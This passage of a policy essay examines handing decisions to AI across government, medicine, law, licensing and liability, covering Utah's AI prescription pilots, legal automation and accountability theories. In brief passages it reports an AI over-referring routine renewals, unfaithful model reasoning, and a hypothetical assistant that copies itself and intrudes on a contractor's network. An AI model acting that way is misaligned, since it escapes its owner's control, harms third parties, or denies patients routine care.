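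The title also draws attention away from the people who control the software. Special anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest on suspicion of steering public tenders to favoured companies. The allegations are unproven and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But although a program cannot take a bribe, it offers limited protection if the people who configure it can be bribed.

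### Lessons from expert agencies

Legislatures already delegate to bodies that know more than they do. The American Congress cannot judge the safety of a new drug, so it delegates the decision to an agency, which may then drift from its purpose or grow too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people who delegate AI governance to AI systems face the same problem, since the systems have more expertise than they do but may be misaligned, and that administrative law offers five lessons for handling it.

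The most general lesson is that a legislature can choose how much control to give up in return for an agency's capability. Too much interference wastes the agency's expertise, and too little lets it choose its own goals. Delegation should also be limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must explicitly delegate any question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might likewise reserve some decisions largely for themselves, such as those about critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

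Procedure can make up for a lack of understanding. A court that cannot tell whether an agency got the chemistry right can still check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than excuses it thought of later. Public consultation brings in local knowledge and makes the outcome more legitimate. It is also often sensible to rely on someone more expert.

One of Caputo's examples is an AI company that has to set the thresholds at which it will test a model thoroughly for dangers. An AI could research and propose the thresholds under clear guidance, but an accountable human might still need to accept or reject them. The company could give an AI more freedom to allocate the budget for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, with human approval for large shifts.

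Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and parts of the analogy are weak. The intelligible principle requirement has rarely limited delegation, since the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking such a principle since 1935. The requirement of true reasons is hard for AI systems to meet because their written reasoning can leave out what influenced them, as Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings will eventually allow better checks than anyone can make on a human official. That may happen, but it can't be relied on yet. Most importantly, an agency has a head whom Congress can summon and a court can order to act. When Congress delegates power to an agency, the agency also takes on part of the duty to answer for it. An AI system does not take on that duty, which is why Caputo's examples repeatedly end with a human involved again.

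A 2025 Supreme Court case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, is perhaps a closer parallel. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate how much money a telephone subsidy fund will need, and those figures determine what telecoms firms must pay. The court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises and the Commission keeps the power to decide. Yet under the Commission's own rules, the resulting rate takes effect if the Commission does nothing for fourteen days. An AI system could easily replace the company, and the Commission would still legally have made the decision.

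### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how far such delegation should go. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

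Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is close to the one between an office and a task, and it explains why "life-critical" is a poor test of what to delegate. A self-driving car that brakes too late can kill someone without changing anyone's rights, whereas a decision to waive Pintarich's interest would have been an exercise of public power even though it endangered no one. Wang and Altman's position is less clear, because a British minister is "in charge" of a million benefit decisions that neither the minister nor any official has looked at.

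Those benefit decisions are also hard to classify under Amodei's distinction. The computer completes a task for the department, but it also determines what a claimant can live on next month. This arrangement probably meets his condition about democratic processes, since Parliament authorised it and can withdraw the authority. But a government could then authorise AI systems to rank tenders, assess taxes, grant licences and draft regulations, each under its own statute and with a minister answerable for it. None of these steps alone would amount to AI governing society. Ministers would keep the legal power to reverse each one, but after some years they might have no officials left who knew how to do the work.

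## Licensing: competence, sign-off and discipline in the professions

In ordinary working life, the rule that reserves a job for a person is usually a licensing requirement. An engineer must satisfy a licensing board that she knows how to design a bridge before she designs one, while a minister can run a transport department without that knowledge. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an essay on the legal limits to automation, puts the share of jobs that need formal certification at around a fifth.

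### What a licence does

To get a licence, a doctor must pass examinations and complete supervised training, which test her competence before she treats anyone alone. The licence then permits her to do things that the law forbids to most people, such as prescribing drugs. It also imposes duties on her personally, such as keeping proper records, and a board can revoke it if she neglects them.

Capable AI systems most undermine the first function of licensing, checking competence. Language models have been passing bar and medical licensing examinations since 2023. An examiner asks a few hundred questions and assumes that someone who answers them well can do the rest of the job. That assumption is less safe for software, which may fail at something no human graduate would get wrong. But a regulator can test software on a hundred thousand past cases, far more than any graduate could work through.

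The main public justification for letting only doctors prescribe is that other people would make mistakes, and it no longer holds if a machine is as competent as a doctor. A doctor's duties and the threat of losing the licence do not depend on skill in the same way. For example, medical boards discipline surgeons who operate drunk, even excellent ones.

Licensing rules mostly determine whether an act is lawful, not whether it takes effect. The lights still work in a house wired by an unlicensed electrician, whereas a layman's absolution has no effect. But some acts reserved for licensed professionals are closer to absolution. A pharmacist may not fill a prescription from someone without authority to write one, and a building department will generally reject structural drawings that lack an engineer's seal.

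### The engineer's seal

An American engineer may seal only work over which she had responsible charge. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which many states follow, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers expects the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and says that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not enough.

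Suppose an engineer uses an AI agent to design a warehouse roof. Under the Society's standard, before sealing the drawings she should settle the design criteria, such as the snow load, choose or approve the structural scheme, follow the main decisions while she can still overrule them, and check the calculations well enough to defend them herself. If she only reviews the agent's finished drawings, she has not met the standard, even if she reads them carefully and they are good.

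The Council's model rules let an engineer take over a job a colleague left unfinished. She must compile her own complete design file, with criteria, calculations and building code research, but need not redo the drafting. If boards treated an AI agent like the departed colleague, she could keep its drawings but would have to repeat its engineering, which would eliminate most of the saving from using the agent.

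The Society's ethics board addressed AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted that engineers may use such software, but found that this engineer had not maintained responsible charge.

An engineer should supervise software even if it calculates better than she does, partly because she may know something about the site that the software doesn't, and partly because she can be disciplined. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change to the way the walkways hung had doubled the load on a connection, and nobody at the structural engineering firm had calculated whether it would hold. The engineers said that custom left the design of such connections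 to the steel fabricator, but Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. A state appeal court upheld this in 1988. An engineer who said that AI normally handles the connections would presumably lose her licence too.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Medicine has gone further than engineering in letting a machine perform a reserved act. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies testing AI products. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs for chronic conditions. They include blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control pills, but no controlled substances. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days,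 but may not start a new one or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's AI renews a prescription. The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. The AI then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has new symptoms or side effects. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

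Human review shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The company seems to expect less review, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases.

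After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure makes the system look slightly better than it is, because second doctors saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the rate of agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they might not notice a question it should have asked. The state has begun an independent review.

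In most of its known mistakes, the system was too cautious. It referred 28% of cases instead of renewing them, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals unnecessary. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the Office thought typical users were well protected. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure later.

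### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the pilot had started. On 20 April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

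The board's medical argument is about competence, and the pilot is a reasonable way to test it, but the AI should be compared with what doctors actually do. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time might be an improvement. The board's complaint that nobody consulted it is stronger, because the sandbox bypasses the people who normally decide when a practitioner has become unsafe.

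The contract changes discipline more than one would expect from the public argument. The state promises not to act against Doctronic for having its AI authorise renewals without a licence. It also promises not to discipline a licensed doctor for being the named prescriber on those renewals, provided the doctor does not deal with the patient or another provider. The state can still punish other misconduct.

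Patients keep their right to sue, and the contract makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. The company must report to the Office every month, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The Office is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, with the power to impose real consequences, though the actor accountable to it is now a company. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that the pilot has malpractice cover for the AI's decisions but describes the law on liability as unsettled.

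### From renewals to new prescriptions

In September 2026 Utah began a pilot with another company, Nolla Health, whose AI can write first prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The system chooses only from treatments that doctors approved in advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

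A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device needing federal permission, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe the creams. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it would not intervene. A decision not to intervene does not make a pilot lawful, and the agency's next head could reverse it.

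Federal law requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law". The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state had authorised it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The FDA's judgement that the system works would replace the doctor's licensing examination, and the state's authorisation would replace the licence. The bill does not specify who would answer to a disciplinary board in the doctor's place.

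Utah has drafted a permanent law to fill that gap. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the state posted on 24 November. If a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, whoever controls the system would count as a healthcare provider and could be sued for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any of them. No sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. The draft also lists kinds of review that do not count, such as approval by a clinician who has too little time to judge each case.

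### Therapy

States have been much stricter about psychotherapy. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Maine followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it.

A therapist in Maine cannot provide therapy through a chatbot, even by supervising it. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that licensed professionals there may use AI for administration and some limited supplementary purposes, but not to make treatment decisions, communicate therapeutically or interact independently with patients. In Utah, however, an AI may renew a patient's prescription for the antidepressant sertraline. This difference is hard to justify by risk, because a supportive message is unlikely to be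 much more dangerous than an antidepressant.

Risk may still explain part of the difference. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose, while a therapist has to respond to whatever the patient says, and a bad reply to a suicidal patient can be fatal. But if risk were the only reason, Maine could have allowed systems that passed a safety test. Banning even supervised conversation suggests that legislators think a therapy patient should have another person listening. That is closer to judgment, one of the five reasons for requiring a person, than to competence.

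As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1580 targeted companies that advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The governor signed it this spring, and the law lets private individuals sue (LexBlog, 2026). A ban on false titles protects people who think they are talking to a therapist, but not those who knowingly confide in a machine. Maine's law is broader, but it may not cover a companion app where people discuss their troubles every night if the app never uses the word "therapy".

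### Garfield and Mazur

England reserves less legal work for licensed practitioners than most American states do. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including appearing in court and conducting litigation, and general legal advice is not one of them. A chatbot that tells a tenant about her rights is therefore not doing work that requires a licence there.

Garfield.Law, which does reserved legal work, uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system drafts everything from a polite reminder, for about £2, to the papers for a small claims hearing. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in 2025 as the first law firm built around AI. The regulator checked how the firm would protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, where the risk of invented authorities is high, and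 it needs the client's approval for each step. The firm must carry the usual insurance, and named solicitors answer for everything the system produces. Co-founder Philip Young, a litigator, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later, much as in Utah.

The regulator authorised a company rather than the software, and the company's solicitors can be struck off. A few months later, a dispute about a human employee cast doubt on whether that arrangement was enough.

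The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover about £50,000 in unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation signed the particulars of claim although he had no practising certificate (Skelton, 2026, *A sigh of relief*). In September 2025 the High Court held that someone in his position could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm this caused, since firms routinely delegate such work and conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime.

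The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that an unauthorised employee may carry out the tasks on behalf of an authorised person who keeps responsibility for them and properly directs and supervises the work. The law then treats the authorised person as conducting the litigation, just as the Carltona principle treats an official's decision as the minister's.

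Software fits this scheme fairly easily, because if a clerk's drafting can count as the solicitor's own, so can Garfield's. But Lady Justice Andrews warned that it is an offence if the unauthorised person is really running the case. LexisNexis (2026) adds that the courts have not settled on a definition of conducting litigation. A solicitor who samples a few files out of thousands might be supervising a very reliable assistant, or might only be putting their name to its work. The court had a human clerk in mind, and it remains open how much a solicitor should check a machine's work.

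### The client, the opponent and the robot lawyer

In the United States, giving someone legal advice about their own case can be unauthorised practice, so chatbots are more exposed there. The best-known dispute, however, was about untested marketing claims rather than licensing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and since early 2025 an order has barred it from making such claims without evidence. The FTC's objection would not apply to a robot lawyer shown to perform as well as a human one.

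In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago for practising law without a licence, among other things. The insurer had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre. It alleges that she then dismissed her lawyer, relied on ChatGPT to try to reopen the case, and burdened the insurer with a large number of filings. OpenAI denies the claims. Licensing laws usually aim to protect clients from bad advisers, but here the complaint comes from the client's opponent. The insurer has a point, since a lawyer who files baseless motions risks sanctions, and that threat protects the other side. However, people without lawyers have always been free to file bad motions, and courts can sanction them too.

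Italy regulates how professionals use AI instead of asking whether the AI itself is practising a profession. Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, which also reserves judicial decisions to magistrates, covers intellectual professions such as law, engineering and accountancy. It limits AI to instrumental and supporting activities and requires the professional's own intellectual work to predominate. To preserve clients' trust, professionals must also tell them in clear, simple and complete terms which AI systems they use.

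The duty to tell clients is easy to defend. The rule about predominance is harder to apply because it does not specify what to measure. If an AI drafts a forty-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends three hours correcting two clauses, she has done nearly all the work by time but very little by length. Quality does not count under the rule, and even a client who knows what the AI did and prefers its draft cannot waive the rule.

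### One human requirement among several

A licence is only one way the law can require a person. Rinehart lists five, and a machine that never made a mistake would affect them quite differently.

| What the rule settles | Rinehart's example | What a faultless machine would change |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Occupational licences | Testing people's skill would lose its point, but discipline would not |
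| Whether humans must be involved | Two-person crews on American freight trains | Little reason would remain, apart from protecting jobs |
| Who decides | A doctor who makes the final diagnosis | The case for a human would weaken where there is one right answer |
| Who controls the machine | The pilot and copilot of a largely automated airliner | The safety case would go |
| Who bears responsibility | Corporate officers who certify filings | Very little |

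Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify for a licence. Licensing does keep a machine from practising independently, but *Mazur* shows how much a licence holder can delegate, so a licensing rule may leave nearly all the work to software. Maine bans machines from therapeutic communication itself, and no supervisor can waive the ban.

Rinehart cites a case about drones as evidence that courts will not help automation. Michael Jones, a photographer in North Carolina, used a drone to make aerial maps and 3D models from which customers could take measurements. The state board for engineers and surveyors told him this was surveying without a licence. He sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected his maps as speech. A federal district court ruled for the board, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit affirmed in May 2024 in *360 Virtual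 Drone Services v. Ritter*. The appeals court treated the licensing law as a regulation of professional conduct that affects speech only incidentally, and thought the state had a sufficient interest in accurate maps and secure property boundaries.

Nobody had to prove that Jones's maps were wrong, which weakens any attempt by a company to defend an AI surveyor by its accuracy. But the court was deciding only what the Constitution permits, so North Carolina's legislature remains free to let drones or AI make such maps.

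### What licences cost

Economists have long suspected that licences protect the people who already hold them. In North Carolina, for example, the dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening, which they offered for less than dentists charged. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

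Studies of prices mostly support critics of licensing. In a 2016 paper, Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared American states with different rules on whether nurse practitioners may treat patients and prescribe without a doctor. Where the rules were looser, a routine child health check cost 3–16% less, with no detectable change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers in an online marketplace for home repairs considered prices and reviews but hardly considered licences. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

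Licensing has sometimes improved quality. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 6–7%. Many midwives had no formal training, so even a basic test could keep out the most dangerous ones. Licensing seems to help most where unlicensed work is bad and customers cannot tell, so the midwife study is weak evidence for requiring a licensed human where a well-tested AI system could do the work.

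Some tasks are reserved to licensed professionals more because of history than because of risk. Nelson quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who calls England's six reserved legal activities "historical anachronisms" that often resulted from political bargaining. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American advocacy group, would require a supermajority for any rule restricting what AI may do in medicine, so that decisions rest on safety data and not on "professional turf wars". ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft posted by a conservative network of state legislators, would recognise AI systems as a new type of healthcare provider. Doctors do have an interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves, but AI companies are also self-interested, since they want to sell them. A supermajority rule would protect AI companies from regulation, much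 as the dental board protected dentists from competition.

Licences also serve purposes that safety data don't measure. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each make one harmful mistake in 10,000 prescription renewals. A harmed patient needs compensation, and other patients need somebody to find out what went wrong and stop it happening again. The doctor carries insurance and can lose her career if she is careless or takes a kickback for prescribing a particular drug, so a system with the same error rate but nobody accountable for it would be the worse choice.

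This reply is weaker where boards do not discipline people. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth draws on years of watching board meetings to argue that boards work hard to keep outsiders out but are far too lenient with dangerous members. If so, the fourth function of a licence is only partly carried out in practice, and a company that Utah can shut down at any time may be under tighter control than many doctors. Insurance does not require a human. An insurer will cover a company's software if it can price the risk, as it does for a self-driving car when the company is responsible for the driving.

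## Accountability: whether it takes a human or only a legal person

An insurer can pay for a self-driving car's crash, but people who want a human in charge usually want more than payment. Their argument tends to run like this:

1. Whoever has power over other people must be able to explain how they used it, face sanctions if they misused it, and make amends.
2. An AI system can do none of these things.
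3. A human must therefore hold any role that carries power over others.

The argument that accountability requires a human also needs the premise that only a human can explain decisions, face sanctions and make amends. Companies seem able to do all three.

The opening premise, that whoever has power over people must answer for it, is also open to doubt. A juror has as much power over a defendant as almost anyone, yet gives no reasons for the verdict. English judges have been unable to punish jurors for their verdicts since 1670, when a court freed the juror Edward Bushell, and a juror who convicts an innocent person owes that person no compensation. Judges are usually immune from lawsuits too. But an appeal court can quash a bad conviction, and the state may pay compensation. So the premise is truer of the court system as a whole than of each person in it, and an AI system could perhaps have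 power over people if somebody else properly answered for it. Philosophers who write about "gaps" in responsibility doubt that anybody could properly answer for an AI system.

### Nobody in control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we may hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and are free to choose between alternatives. This principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

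Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not predict what the lift would learn there, even if it could prove mathematically that waiting times would eventually reach a minimum. The mistake is not a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that such cases will become more common because society will not give up these machines.

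The obvious reply to Matthias is that the manufacturer chose to sell a lift it knew would make mistakes. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the danger, but he treats this as a separate point when it looks like the main one. The law can make a zoo pay for the damage an escaped tiger does, even though the zoo does not control the tiger. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his argument is much weaker when applied to the duty to pay than to blame.

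He has a better answer to people who want an expert to check each decision. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software.

### Nobody to blame

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates payment from blame. He thinks that lawmakers can close gaps in compensation. They can impose strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, or vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's acts, or they can set up a public insurance fund. Gaps in blame are harder to close:

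1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the makers and programmers behind them.
4. But the robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and the makers will not be culpable either.
5. People will therefore look for a culprit and find none.

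Danaher supports the claim about human psychology with experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to what the offender deserves. Attacks on self-driving vans also provide some evidence. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at the vans and slashed their tyres.

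The claim about makers is the weak step. Danaher counts people as culpable if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and a company that skips safety tests to meet a launch date may well be reckless. The remaining cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care. Such cases also occur without robots, as when a careful driver's tyre bursts and causes a crash, and nobody thinks the law has failed when no one goes to prison for it. Robots may differ because these cases could become more common, and because a robot's swerve looks much more like somebody's act than a burst tyre does.

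Danaher does not conclude that people should stop using robots. His argument supports requiring a human only if having someone to blame is a good reason to appoint a person, and it is a poor reason if that person could not have prevented the harm. The objection is more serious in war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* traces its fullest version to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that just war requires a morally responsible agent behind every decision to kill.

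### The judge who has been updated

*What is it like to be a Judge*, a 2026 preprint, argues that an AI judge cannot be bound by an obligation, because an obligation needs someone who continues to owe it. A human judge who sends someone to prison still has the same conscience when the appeal is heard, but by then a developer may have retrained or replaced an AI judge. The preprint compares the judge with the feoffee to uses, a medieval landholder who held land for someone else's benefit. The Court of Chancery could enforce that arrangement by binding the landholder's conscience.

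Replacing a model creates a practical difficulty, because an appeal court may want to know why the system decided as it did. But a law could require the court service to keep the old version so that auditors could still test it.

An archived copy preserves the evidence, but it cannot owe anybody anything. Human judges also die before appeals are heard, and the appeals go ahead because they are against the judgment. If the state pays compensation for a wrongful imprisonment, it pays whether or not the judge is still alive. The argument therefore shows that power over people needs a lasting party to answer for it, but that party is usually an institution already.

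The papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, discusses the chain of responsibility for AI. A chain describes accountability here better than a single enduring conscience does, because the people who built a system, bought it and approved its use can each answer for their own part after the model is gone. This helps only if someone has recorded who they were.

### Companies as trustees and executors

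Lawyers once made the same objections to companies. In 1765 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not be an executor because it could not swear the oath. He wrote that it could not be a trustee either, partly because no court could imprison it to make it perform the trust.

Companies now routinely act as executors and trustees, offices that carry power over other people's money. A bank's trust company may spend years on a dead customer's estate, collecting debts, selling the house and holding a grandchild's share until the child grows up. English law prefers a company in one respect. A buyer of land held in trust cannot safely pay a single human trustee, who cannot give a valid receipt for the price, but a trust corporation can. To qualify as one, an ordinary commercial company generally needs at least £250,000 of issued capital, with £100,000 of it paid up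 in cash. The rule makes sense if the beneficiaries need a trustee that has money and will not die or disappear.

Blackstone's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some new kind of entity can never hold an office. But companies overcame his objections by having humans act for them, as when an officer swears the executor's oath on the company's behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that corporate responsibility stays "tethered to identifiable humans", since a company acts through its board and its officers can be personally liable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly points out that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people. The trust company therefore shows that an entity other than a human can hold an office of trust, but not that an organisation with no humans in it could.

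The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, although the others may be companies. Without that rule, company A could be the only director of company B, and B the only director of A, so an investigator tracing the directors would never reach a human. A court can disqualify a human director for up to fifteen years, and prosecutors can bring charges. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, goes further and requires every director to be a natural person.

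The British rule guarantees that a human director can be found, but not that this person runs the company. Directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, so a director who approved whatever an AI agent proposed would probably breach it, though the company's contracts would still stand.

### The car and the ship

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for driving from the person in the seat to a company. Before a car may drive itself on the road, the government must authorise it, and it must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically a manufacturer or software developer. The Act requires this entity to have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the car safe and legal. While the car drives itself, the person in the seat generally commits no offence through the way it drives. The scheme's safety principles must aim for self-driving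 cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

If the car jumps a red light, the government can order the company to correct the problem, make it compensate road users who suffered a loss, fine it, or withdraw the authorisation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that a 2018 Act also made insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Much of the 2024 Act still depends on further regulations, and Carrilho, of the information service Net Zero Compare, reports that the government aims to implement it fully in 2027.

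The drafters also placed some duties on individuals. The government can require the company to produce a particular employee for an interview, and the employee commits a crime by lying or by refusing to answer without a reasonable excuse. Regulations can also make the company nominate an individual, who has to consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. A company that supplies false safety information, or withholds required information, commits an offence. So does the nominated individual, unless he or she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen for an aggravated offence, in which the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured somebody.

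The company is therefore responsible for the driving, while individual people are responsible for the truth of what it tells the government about it. Parliament also seems to have accepted a small version of Danaher's gap, since no one can be imprisoned under the Act for a pedestrian's death if the car was carefully built and everyone told the truth about it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, keeps a human accountable in its code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The master, or captain, has overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the IMO expects a binding version to come into force in 2032.

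Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* explains how the master's role works. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if there are people on the ship. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and an incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master should be able to override the ship's navigation system, and the systems should keep their records for at least 30 days.

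Part of the reason for the difference is probably that driving is a task that gives a motorist no authority over anyone, whereas a ship's master holds an office. The master commands a crew, has an overriding authority that the shipowner's safety system is supposed to protect, and has a duty under the law of the sea to help people in distress. This explanation is somewhat weaker for a ship with no crew. For such a ship, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may matter more than the distinction between a task and an office, because it requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, and the IMO cannot change the convention through a safety code.

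The code does not decide who is liable after a collision. Neves da Luz also warns of a "capability gap", in which the master is formally responsible but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. By contrast, a company that takes responsibility for a car's driving at least controls the car's software.

### An AI system with its own money

Companies can hold property and owe damages, and a legislature could in principle let AI systems do the same. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission cautioned against it and recommended attaching liability to existing people and companies. The usual objection is practical. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI cannot go to jail and may have no assets beyond what its creators gave it, so its creators could use it to avoid liability. *How Should the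 Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) allows that compulsory insurance or human oversight might prevent this, though doing so would require substantially restructuring the law.

It is also hard to identify which AI would be held accountable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets his AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision, or even how many separate agents there were, so a court that wanted to punish the AI would not know which one to punish.

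The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a unique digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other systems. Each of the A-corp's acts can therefore be traced to an identifiable owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

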